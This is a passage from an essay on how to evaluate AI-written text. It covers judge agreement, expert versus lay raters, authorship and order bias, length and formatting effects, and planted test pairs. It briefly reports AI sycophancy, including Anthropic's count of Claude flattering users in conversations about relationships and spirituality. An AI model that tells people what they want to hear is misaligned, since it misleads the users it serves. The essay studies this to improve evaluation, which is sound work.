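Five professional copy-editors tried out the scheme, and three of them then marked the main set of texts. Shaib and colleagues describe this set as 150 news articles and 100 short answers to search queries, though their counts for each editor imply about 123 different articles. The articles included both human-written and AI versions. For each text, an editor first said whether it was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and labelled each fault.

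Across all the texts, every kind of fault made a text more likely to be judged slop, with relevance the strongest predictor, followed by density and tone. But the significant predictors depended on what the text was for. In news articles, they were coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias. In short search answers, they were factual errors and poor structure, so an evaluator who applied the news list to them would be checking for the wrong faults.

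The editors gave their verdict before marking any passages, which weakens this result somewhat. An editor who had called an article slop may then have looked harder for faults in it.

The editors agreed poorly on whether an article was slop. On average, they called 34 per cent of the articles slop. Two people who each did that at random would agree on about 55 per cent of articles (0.34² + 0.66² ≈ 0.55). Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond that chance level, with 0 for no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The three pairs of editors scored −0.15, 0.06 and 0.29, which means they agreed on about 48, 58 and 68 per cent of articles if each editor's rate was close to the average. Kappa tends to be low when one verdict is much rarer than the other, so Shaib and colleagues also used a measure that is less sensitive to this. It gave 0.12, 0.28 and 0.42, which they call fair to moderate.

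When the same editors highlighted passages, between 65 and 80 per cent of one editor's marks overlapped with another's, although people who mark a lot of text will overlap to some extent by chance. The pair with the 80 per cent overlap also had the kappa of −0.15, so these two editors found problems in largely the same places but still disagreed about whether the articles were slop. They may have differed over how flawed an article must be to count as slop, which the instructions left to them.

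Agreement also varied with the kind of fault. On the second measure it was 0.76 for factual errors and 0.67 for bias, but only 0.22 for relevance and 0.20 for tone, even though relevance was the best predictor of the verdict and tone was among the next best. Shaib and colleagues attribute the low agreement on the verdict partly to subjectivity. Another likely cause is that relevance depends on the reader, and an editor with no particular reader in mind has to imagine one. In an article about cosmetic procedures, a paragraph on Roman surgery is padding for a patient but may be the best part for a historian.

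This favours criteria that name the reader and ask judges to mark specific passages. Judges asked "Is the report relevant?" may each imagine a different manager. If they are asked to "mark every paragraph she could skip and still make the same decision", they have the same manager in mind and can compare their marks when they disagree. The same evidence also suggests basing the sinking condition on factual accuracy, where agreement was highest. But an evaluator shouldn't drop relevance and tone because judges disagree about them, since the remaining standard would be easy to apply but would miss much of what made these editors call a text slop.

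### What developers say they aim for

Developers also write standards for millions of recipients at once. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec, its public rulebook for its models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI faults both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might react to relevant information or a chance to think again, raise those points where appropriate, and leave the decision to the user.

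Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI's new Model Spec asks the model not to tell people what it thinks they want to hear. In March, when an earlier version was in force, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) listed avoiding sycophancy among the model's defaults and described a commitment to train for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

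The new Spec has less detail on length because OpenAI removed most of the style rules. A model now has to infer the right length largely from broader aims, such as understanding what the person wants. OpenAI still adjusts length in the models themselves. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant meant to produce fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses".

Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. A tester can look for breaches of a rule against telling people what they want to hear, but has to infer a trait from conduct in many situations. Anthropic has nevertheless counted acts of flattery. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its spring 2026 finding that Claude was sycophantic in 38 per cent of conversations about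 spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships, two subjects that Anthropic singled out as exceptions. Cheng's participants were also asking about relationships.

Anyone with access to a model can test it for flattery by submitting the same business plan twice, once as their own work and once as a rival's, and seeing whether the assessment changes. They can also ask about the supplier contract, first on behalf of the manager and then on behalf of the board. If both answers run to five pages, the model is not fitting length to what each recipient needs.

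Serving someone's considered interests is much harder to test from a transcript. A judge can see whether the model mentioned a consequence the user had overlooked, but has to ask the user whether they were glad to hear it.

OpenAI's published tests cover as many statements in the Spec as possible, with a few examples each. OpenAI reports compliance in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models, measured against an older version of the Spec. An overall score like that could hide a poor result on flattery. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* adds that outsiders often can't tell whether a behaviour named in a developer's specification has a matching test. As Constantin notes, OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

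### Who may say that a pleasing output did not serve someone

Suppose a man enjoys a reply that tells him he was right to stop speaking to a friend, and an evaluator marks it as a failure. He could fairly question the evaluator's right to judge, since he has known the friend for years and the evaluator has read one conversation. The evaluator can easily mistake what they would have liked in his place for what would serve him, and a developer who trains on such judgements will impose that preference on everyone who uses the model.

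The best answer to this objection appeals to the man's own later judgement. The Model Spec gives the example of a user who might regret sending an angry email. If, a month later and knowing how his friend reacted, the man wishes the AI's reply had made him stop and think, the evaluator is only recording his criticism and doesn't have to claim better taste than his. The test can also favour enjoyment, since a person who is still glad of a silly poem a month later was well served by it.

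The reply is weakest where flattery is most effective, because the output can also shape how the person later judges it. Cheng's participants came away more convinced that they were right. If the man never apologises and the friendship ends, he may conclude that his friend was unreasonable and that the model gave him excellent advice. The evaluator can answer that the man would think differently if he knew everything, but then the evaluator is choosing what he ought to know, and the man can repeat his original complaint.

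A later judgement isn't always better, either. Hume's reader who loves Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty isn't wrong at either age, so it is unclear why his later taste should overrule his earlier one. People also regret sound decisions that happened to turn out badly. And evaluators usually need a verdict today, so they have to predict what the person will think later. They again risk what OpenAI describes, treating a guess about what someone will eventually decide as a decision that person has already made.

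His later judgement also leaves out the friend, who may have lost something by the quarrel even if the man never regrets it. That is a good reason to criticise the reply, but an evaluator who objects to that harm should say so and not present the objection as a finding about what the man really wanted.

An evaluator can avoid part of the difficulty by asking the recipient earlier. If the man fills in the six entries himself, or at least says what he wants from the conversation, the evaluator can judge the response on the man's own terms. Empty reassurance, however pleasant to read, doesn't answer "Tell me whether I was unfair", but sympathy may be exactly what serves him if he says "I need to complain about this for ten minutes". The manager's case was easy because she had said she was deciding whether to renew.

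Most people who ask a chatbot a question don't say what would serve them, and nobody follows up with them a month later. The evaluator is then judging for an imagined recipient, and should report what users preferred separately from how the reply affected them. For example, one finding might be that users preferred a reply, and another that it left them less willing to apologise. A developer who reads both can't treat the preference as proof that the reply did users good.

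## Choosing the people who judge

The manager can't read hundreds of answers, so someone else has to judge them for her. An evaluator can recruit a general crowd, hire experts, or ask a sample of real recipients.

Five hundred office workers recruited online could say which of the two contract answers is easier to follow, and their votes would be a good guide to first impressions. Few of them would know whether B reads clause 14 correctly, even with the contract in front of them. A contract lawyer would know, but might mark B down for ignoring an indemnity clause that has no bearing on the manager's decision. The manager has no legal training, so she can't tell whether B has misread the clause, but she can say whether B told her anything new and whether she could act on it in five minutes.

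Crowd raters are the right judges when an output has to be clear or pleasing to people like them. Experts are needed when noticing a fault takes knowledge or practice, and recipients are the best judges of whether an output fits their needs.

Expert judges also cost more than general readers. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) paid writers from leading American writing programmes $75 to compare the quality of ten pairs of short passages, or $7.50 a pair. They paid general readers, recruited through the research site Prolific, about $15 an hour. If a pair took those readers five minutes, it cost $1.25, a sixth of the expert price. Recipients may charge nothing, but judging takes time that the output was supposed to save them.

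### Where lay readers and experts disagree

An early study of poems showed how far untrained readers can favour AI writing. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and had ChatGPT 3.5 write five in the style of each. The 1,634 people who tried to tell them apart were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 696 people rated ten of the poems, five by AI and five by the poets. On a seven-point scale for overall quality, they rated the AI poems about one point higher, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. All five AI poems scored above all five by the poets.

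Nine in ten of the people who tried to identify the poems read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggest that these readers found the AI poems easier to understand and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disagreed with the ratings in his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). But Porter and Machery didn't ask a panel of poets to rate the same poems, so their experiment can't show how far experts would have differed.

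Chakrabarty and colleagues had both writers and general readers judge the same texts. They asked 28 writers to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words, and gave three models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the same brief. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human passages with AI ones, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. In a second round, the AI passages came from versions of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, each on the complete books of one of 30 living authors.

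| Share choosing the AI passage (odds ratio) | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, writers | about 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| Quality, general readers | about 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| Closeness to the author's style, writers | about 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Closeness to the author's style, general readers | about 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. If readers choose the AI passage 58 per cent of the time, its odds of winning are 58/42, or 1.38, and the human passage's are 42/58, or 0.72. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.9, so a ratio of 1.87 means 58 votes in a hundred, well short of two to one. The study gives the percentages for the fine-tuned models, and the same arithmetic gives them for the prompted ones.

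The writers and the general readers disagreed about the prompted models, but both preferred the fine-tuned ones. Clichés seem to be part of the reason. Software for detecting AI text flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. The more machine-like the detector rated a prompted passage, the less the writers liked it, while general readers minded much less. Clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of the link between the detector's ratings and the writers' preferences.

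In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons the 28 writers and an earlier sample of 131 lay judges gave for their choices. The lay judges mostly praised flow and clarity, often saying a passage was easier to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives and whether an image or sentence structure served the meaning.

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas found an even wider split in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*. They asked 60 people and 60 models to write stories of about five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The experts, two graduate psychology students with creative-writing experience, rated the human stories 1.25 points higher for creativity on a five-point scale, while 96 lay judges rated the AI stories about 1.2 points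 higher.

Lay and expert raters seem to have rewarded different things. Lay scores rose with the number of different words in a story. Expert scores did not, and their best predictor was how much a story's meaning differed from that of other stories written from the same three words. Lay scores fell as that difference grew.

The difference between the experts and the lay judges may have less to do with training than it appears. The two experts rated all 431 stories. The lay judges gave five ratings to each of 273 stories, or about 14 stories per person. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in the AI stories, while no five-word phrase occurred more than twice in the human ones. Somebody who reads 431 stories will notice that repetition, which somebody who reads 14 may miss. An evaluator who can't afford experts could therefore try giving lay judges many more stories to read before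 they vote. Whether repetition across stories should count depends on the recipient, since it matters to a magazine editor reading many submissions but hardly to a parent who wants one bedtime story.

### What a quiz of five passages can measure

In March 2026, The New York Times published an online quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson. Readers chose the passage that read better to them, according to FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026). More than 86,000 people took part. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54 per cent preferred the AI text, and they count the quiz as support for their own findings.

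Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the AI passages. According to the quiz's description, quoted in the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026), the model chose an existing piece of strong writing and then wrote its own version. The blogger objects that the AI therefore chose the writing it was compared against, and that not all of it was especially good. Claude also had the original to work from, so the quiz didn't test whether it could find something worth writing about.

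The online essay *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* reports Claude's share of the vote in each pair as 50 per cent against Cormac McCarthy, 49 against Ursula Le Guin, 65 against Carl Sagan, 44 against Hilary Mantel and 48 against Elizabeth Bishop. The average is 51 per cent, a little below the reported total. Without the Sagan passage it drops to just under 48, so Claude's overall lead depends on the choice of one excerpt.

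If all 86,000 readers judged every pair, the margin of error on each result would be about a third of a percentage point, but the results would still cover only five pairs. A study of how Claude compares with good writers needs many more passages and could use far fewer readers.

The excerpts are also very short. FlowingData points out that they don't need sustained coherence, and says longer pieces would probably favour human writers for now. Mantel's lines about the power of concealment come from a long novel about a man who lives by it, and someone who reads only three sentences can't tell whether the rest of the book bears them out.

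Even a short passage can be worth rereading. *Hot take* admires Le Guin's "To light a candle is to cast a shadow" because it is true of real candles as well as of magic. Claude's version gives the reader no reason to believe its claim that a fever brought down in one place will rise somewhere else. But people who read slowly can still disagree. The same essay dismisses Claude's answer to Mantel as a string of unsupported assertions, while a commenter defends that answer at length as a clever passage about hidden meanings that has a hidden meaning itself.

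### Hiding who wrote it

In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Max Read raises a different objection to such quizzes. He argues that people want to prefer human writing, so they guess which passage a person wrote and choose that one. On this view, the votes mostly measure how well people's ideas about AI style match how current models write.

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) measured how much people's beliefs about who wrote a text can change their judgement of it. They took 30 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They then asked 556 people to choose the version that better matched the named style. One group saw no authorship labels, another saw the correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped.

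People chose the AI version 55.3 per cent of the time without labels, 47.8 per cent with true labels and 61.5 per cent with swapped labels. Swapping the labels on identical texts raised the AI version's share by 13.7 percentage points. When thirteen AI models did the same task, the share rose by 34.3 points, from 29.8 to 64.1 per cent. The models' stated reasons also changed to fit the labels. One model's response described GPT-4's Cockney version as standard English with some slang under the true label, and as natural and unforced under the false one.

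The labels for the human participants named Queneau and his translator, so part of the 13.7 points may reflect a famous name. Haverals and Martin tested neutral labels only on the models, whose bias stayed about as large. The task was also to match a style, which is narrower than judging quality. Still, other research also suggests that readers favour writing they believe is human. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants gave lower ratings to writing they believed a machine had produced. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports a study of 1,682 readers by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg. AI stories scored 6 per cent higher for quality, and readers especially liked them when they wrongly believed that a person had written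 them.

An evaluator who wants judges to assess the text itself should therefore hide who or what wrote it until every judge has finished. That means removing names and giveaway phrases such as "Here is the rewritten version", and keeping any mention of AI out of the instructions, as Haverals and Martin did for their unlabelled group.

Judges will still guess whether a person or a machine wrote each text. Ismayilzada's lay judges identified the author correctly 81 per cent of the time, and the two experts 94 per cent. The experts may have marked some stories down because they recognised them as AI-written. But the lay judges also recognised most of the AI stories and still rated them higher, which counts against Read's theory that people simply vote for whatever they think is human. The evaluator can ask judges to guess the author after they have given their verdicts, then check whether the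 guesses predict the verdicts. This check is imperfect, because liking a text may also lead people to guess that a human wrote it.

Sometimes a text's value to the recipient depends partly on who wrote it. A widow reading a letter of condolence may care a great deal whether her husband's friend wrote it. In such cases, the evaluator should ask a separate question with the true authorship shown, and report the answer beside the blind verdict.

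### Agreement without a definition

For work that nobody can define in advance, the psychologist Teresa Amabile published the Consensual Assessment Technique in 1982. She treats a work as creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is, which makes the method a practical relative of Hume's joint verdict of good critics. It works like this:

1. Everyone who produces work gets the same task, which has to be open enough to allow many good responses.
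2. The researcher recruits judges with experience in the field, who work alone and do not discuss the pieces.
3. Nobody defines creativity for the judges or trains them to agree. Each relies on their own sense of it.
4. Each judge sees the pieces in a different random order and rates them against one another, not against masterpieces.
5. The judges also rate other qualities, such as technical skill and how much they like the piece, so that the researcher can check whether "creative" is just another word for "well made" or "pleasant".
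6. The researcher calculates how far the judges agree and averages their scores only if the agreement is high enough.

The third step seems to conflict with writing down a standard before reading anything. An evaluator can do both by telling the judges who the recipient is and what the piece is for, and leaving them to decide what makes it good. Ismayilzada and colleagues followed the method but defined their terms for the judges. The fifth step then showed that the experts' ratings for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness were so highly correlated (0.83 to 0.89) that the four scales measured almost the same thing.

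When more than two judges choose between two outputs, Fleiss' kappa measures their agreement, extending the kappa used for the copy-editors. For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces. The rest comes from differences between judges and from chance.

Both can describe a single judge's reliability, but an average over several judges is steadier. If one judge has reliability r, the average of k judges has a reliability of about

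kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In Chakrabarty's comparisons of prompted models for quality, kappa was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08 among general readers. Treating kappa as r, the reliability of a single judge, gives a rough combined reliability of 1.23/1.82 = 0.68 for the three writers who judged each pair and 1.52/2.44 = 0.62 for the 19 general readers. At five minutes a pair, the writers would have cost $22.50 and the readers about $24. The evaluator could have hired either panel for about the same money and got similar reliability, but the two panels preferred opposite sides.

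High agreement therefore doesn't show that a panel is right. In Ismayilzada's study, three language models agreed with one another more closely than the other judges did, with intraclass correlations of at least 0.86 for the story ratings. Their ratings leaned the same way as the lay readers' ratings, by an even wider margin.

Low agreement between judges can be noise. To check, an evaluator can show each judge some of the same pairs again a week later. Judges who often reverse their own choices are tired, careless or unable to tell the outputs apart, and adding judges or giving them more time to read may help.

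If the judges repeat their own choices but disagree with one another, the standard may be vague, as it may have been for the copy-editors. The evaluator can then describe the recipient more precisely and check whether the judges agree more on a new batch.

If they remain divided, their tastes may really differ. Suppose ten people compare plain and ornate versions of 50 stories, and six always choose the plain one while four always choose the ornate. Kappa is about −0.1, slightly worse than chance, even though each person chose consistently. Declaring the plain style the winner would mean giving four in ten readers a style they dislike every time. It is more useful to report that there are two audiences and how large each one is.

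### Expert readers for hire

Surge AI built a leaderboard called Hemingway-bench around slower, more expert reading. It recruited screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copy-editors and other experienced writers from its own platform. They made more than 5,000 blind comparisons of models' answers to requests for writing as varied as bedtime stories, letters to landlords and 1950s Beat poetry. They also scored the answers on eight qualities, including coherence, humour and whether the answer reflected what the person wanted but hadn't said.

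Surge AI criticises popular voting sites because users often decide within seconds, which favours confident prose and tidy formatting. It reports seeing stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. A quick voter misses that kind of error, but a patient reader could catch it without a writing degree.

Some of the judges' comments are about appropriateness. One model was asked for a casual thank-you note to go with a cup of coffee for the staff of a child's school. Its note included the hope that the steam would fog their glasses as their compassion had blurred the family's fears. The judge wrote that such metaphors might suit an award speech but were awkward here. That sounds right, although the judge was imagining the staff's reaction, and a few teachers could easily have confirmed it.

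Gemini 3 Flash came first, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the method now matters more than the ranking. Surge AI sells this kind of expert labour to AI developers, so it gains if they conclude that crowds and automatic graders can't judge writing. It chose its judges partly by their scores on its own platform, which could favour people who share the platform's idea of good writing. It reports that several judges all preferred the same version of one story, but a buyer should ask how often judges agreed across all 5,000 comparisons, and ask for a repeat with writers whom Surge AI did not select.

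### Should expert taste prevail?

The case for using experts assumes that they notice real differences in quality, but they may instead have learned the same fashions. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl on American writing programmes, whose slogan changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. The 28 judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study were between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and nearly all came from such programmes. Some of their agreement could come from having had similar teachers, and a panel from another country or generation might agree just as closely on different judgements.

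Whose opinion matters also depends on who the work is for. Chakrabarty and colleagues regard the general readers as closer to the book-buying public than the writers are. If a publisher wants a thriller that people will enjoy on a train, a panel of poets may find it clumsy, but that doesn't show that passengers are wrong to enjoy it. The publisher would learn more by asking passengers, provided they read the whole book and not just its best page.

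In the experts' defence, some of their objections don't depend on fashion. They can point to the missing chair or the metaphor that makes no sense, and other readers can check. The writers in Chakrabarty's study, judging without labels, rejected the prompted passages but preferred the fine-tuned ones, which is hard to explain as mere prejudice against machines. This doesn't prove that their taste was right, but it suggests that they were responding to the writing.

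An evaluator can give more weight to an expert's objection when lay readers accept it after someone points it out. If they see the fault and still don't care, the expert has learned that it doesn't matter to that audience. This test wouldn't work for errors that take expert knowledge to understand. In the contract case, the lawyer should be able to reject an answer that misreads clause 14, whatever the manager thinks of it, but the manager should choose among the remaining answers.

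Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and told them that they had sometimes preferred AI passages. Many said that they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to question their own expertise. But failing to identify the author doesn't mean they misjudged the text, and a passage they had found good did not become worse when they learned where it came from. Some concluded that the value of writing lies more in its process and intention than in the quality of the result. That may be a sound reason to care who wrote a novel, but a judge can't use it to compare two unlabelled pages.

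## Setting up a comparison that polish cannot decide

Even well-chosen judges may pick a tidy five-page answer over a two-sentence one if they see them side by side and have a minute to decide. An evaluator can set up the comparison so that polish counts for less, though judges will still notice it.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, measured how far an ordinary comparison can go wrong. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways and edited the results by hand. The answers ran to about 100 or 50 words. Some were correct, some contained factual errors, and some had the spelling or grammar mistakes of a person learning English. A crowd of 377 online workers made 5,280 comparisons, and 20 people with master's degrees judged a sample of 200. These are some of the resulting ratings, on the scale that chess players use:

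| Answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

On this scale, an answer that leads by d points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. The crowd rated the long answer with major errors 55 points above the short correct one, which means it should win about 58 per cent of the time. The experts rated it 137 points below, which lowers that to 31 per cent. The crowd also rated answers with major errors about the same as answers with bad grammar.

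These errors took no expertise to spot. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

Seven design choices make such results less likely:

| Design choice | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Hide who or what produced each output | Votes for a name |
| 2. Swap the order | An advantage from coming first or second |
| 3. Match length, unless brevity is part of what the recipient needs | Volume passing for thoroughness |
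| 4. Equalise the formatting | Votes for bold type and lists |
| 5. Make judges show that they read to the end | Verdicts on the opening paragraph |
| 6. Have someone check the checkable claims | Confident errors passing as facts |
| 7. Ask about the intended use before the overall verdict | Answers to "Which looks better?" |

### Source and order

The first step is to remove source names from the outputs, because names can sway even a judgement of logic. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 505 people looked for fallacies in the same news comments under different source labels. The labels biased people more than they biased language models.

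The order in which answers are shown also affects judgements. In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 and another model judge tended to prefer the first answer, while the experts tended to prefer the second. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) puts the effect of order on model judges at 1.23 times the median difference that an evaluation is meant to detect.

Suppose B would get 55 per cent of the votes if order had no effect, but being shown first adds ten percentage points to an output's share. If A always comes first, B gets 45 per cent and loses. If half the judges see B first, B gets 65 per cent from them and 45 per cent from the rest, which averages to 55. When the winner changes with the order, the evaluator should report that as well, since the panel may be unable to separate the two outputs.

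### Length

Long answers often win comparisons, but they also tend to contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) treats the quality of an answer as the sum of two parts. *Desirability* covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and doesn't depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, and usually grows with length. The paper estimates it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the answer is, given the question.

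One experiment used GPT-4 as the judge to compare altered answers with GPT-4's normal ones. Answers pasted three times, which added length but no information, won less than half the time. Asking for more detail raised the win rate to 66 per cent, and asking for brevity cut it to 16 per cent.

They then prompted the model to act as an expert and give a "richly detailed" response that was relevant and logical throughout. A model compared with its own normal answers should score 50 per cent. With this prompt, GPT-4 scored 70.16 per cent on the 805 requests of AlpacaEval, a standard test, even though the prompt gave it no new knowledge.

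Their remedy, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. They generated references for five ranges, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000. The same prompt then scored 57.81 per cent, so matching removed about three-fifths of the gain. With human judges, its score fell similarly, from 66.70 per cent before matching to 58.88 per cent after. The match is loose, however, since a 40-word answer may still be compared with one of 190 words.

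Matching answers by length also hides the advantage of brevity when the recipient needs a short answer. AdapAlpaca would compare B with other very short answers and A with other long reports. Each might win in its own range, and the evaluator would not learn that the manager was better off with two sentences. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that cutting or expanding an answer to fit a range can change its meaning or quality.

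If the manager has five minutes, the evaluator can keep the outputs at their original lengths and tell the judges about the time limit. Alternatively, the evaluator can give both models the same length limit before they write. A model limited to two sentences has to choose between clause 14 and the service history, which tests whether it can identify the one that matters.

In some fields, extra length may be a merit. Good legal advice, for example, often has to cover exceptions. For 300 comparisons of legal outputs, *JudgmentBench* (2026) regenerated the weaker output to reverse which of the two was longer, then had judges compare the pair again. Suppose the better output wins 80 per cent of the time when it is longer and 60 per cent when it is shorter. If being longer helps it as much as being shorter hurts it, it would win about 70 per cent of the time at equal length.

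### Formatting

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built 200 pairs of answers for each feature they tested, with the two answers in a pair identical except for that feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5 per cent of the time and the version with a list about 76 per cent, with a tie counted as half a win.

Their evidence about people is weaker because it comes from ordinary votes. Among nearly 50,000 votes by users of a chatbot comparison site, 7.6 per cent of the winning answers contained bold type, against 4.5 per cent of the losing ones, but the winning answers may also have been better in other ways.

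The simplest precaution is to convert both outputs to plain text or put them in the same template. But formatting can help a reader, and a table is often the best way to compare six suppliers. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to find scientific texts clearer after a model had polished them, so removing all polish may also remove an improvement in clarity.

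An evaluator who tidies the formatting should leave each point where it is. The decisive clause is hard to find in Answer A, and moving it would fix a fault that the judges are supposed to notice.

### Reading and checking

Wu and Aji made their crowd wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict. Reading two 100-word answers at an ordinary pace takes about 50 seconds, so the delay couldn't ensure that anyone finished reading. A longer timer may not help much. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), the time people spent judging whether claims were true had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.099). It is better to ask for something only a reader could supply, such as the sentence most likely to change the manager's decision.

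People can read an answer carefully without checking its facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2023) included some answers that belonged to a different question, and crowd workers rated them below the other answer more than 97 per cent of the time. The workers were clearly paying attention, but in a second experiment a similar crowd missed most of the factual errors.

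For that experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five then-current models hidden instructions to answer in an authoritative or hesitant tone, or in simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of those themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error.

| Tone | Crowd | Researchers |
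|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd found fewer errors as the answers became more assertive, even though the researchers found more. Complex language did not significantly change how many errors the crowd found. The researchers' error rates are rough because they come from only about 60 answers per style, and the hesitant answers may have had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

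The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60p a pair, and the median pay of more than £13 an hour implies that the typical worker spent under three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers. Asking about accuracy separately isn't enough either. When Wu and Aji did so, the crowd rated short answers with major errors 955 for accuracy and short correct ones 963. An evaluator should therefore pay someone to check the claims first, then give the results to the judges. For the supplier contract, the checker would read clause 14.

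A long explanation is no substitute for this. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people AI answers to 40 questions each and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The answers came in three lengths and opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". One model's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and the stated confidence.

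Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and those who answered trivia questions were told not to look anything up, so the result applies best to judges who can't or don't check.

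How confidently an answer was worded also had a strong effect. But an evaluator shouldn't delete every "I am not sure" to equalise the tone, because justified doubt is useful to the reader. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal estimate of its accuracy, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Asking about the use first

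What judges do first affects their overall verdict. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores followed specific errors more closely when people had checked for those errors before scoring. An evaluator can use this by first asking judges about each output, "If the manager had only this output and five minutes, what would she do about the contract, and would that be a mistake?" and then asking which output is better.

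The same effect could do harm if an evaluator first asked how many aspects of the contract each answer covered, because that question would steer judges towards A. The opening question should come from the standard the evaluator wrote before reading any outputs.

Zhang and colleagues found weaker format preferences in a dataset where GPT-4 had first rated qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. They suggest the ratings may be why, though that is not the only difference between this dataset and the others.

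It may also help to have judges score each output's accuracy separately before they compare the two, which gets some of the benefit of both methods. With model judges, *Ask Which, Not How Good* finds that comparisons give more reliable results than separate scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) finds that comparisons are more easily swayed by an assertive or wordy answer. Both findings can be true, because a judge may favour such answers every time.

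### Testing the panel with planted pairs

A panel may still vote for polish after all this, and its ordinary votes won't show whether it did. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot comparison site, found that models that used more bold type, lists and headings tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. The formatting may have won votes, or better models may use more of it. The study concludes that only an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed can separate these explanations.

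An evaluator can run a small experiment of this kind by hiding planted pairs among the real ones:

1. Take a plain output that a competent person has checked. Make a polished version with the same claims, adding headings, bold type and a confident opening. The panel compares the plain version with the polished one.
2. Copy the polished version and damage its content. In the contract case, change 20 per cent to 2 per cent, or delete the price clause. The panel compares the sound version with the damaged one.
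3. Before the panel votes, ask the competent person to confirm that the polish left the claims alone and that the damage would mislead the recipient.

No judge should see more than one pair made from the same output, or they may guess what is being tested. Some of the damage should be deletions, since people may fill in what is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people seldom noticed a missing step in a chain of reasoning.

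Suppose four panels each judge 100 pairs of each kind. The results below are invented, and the last column is a calculation.

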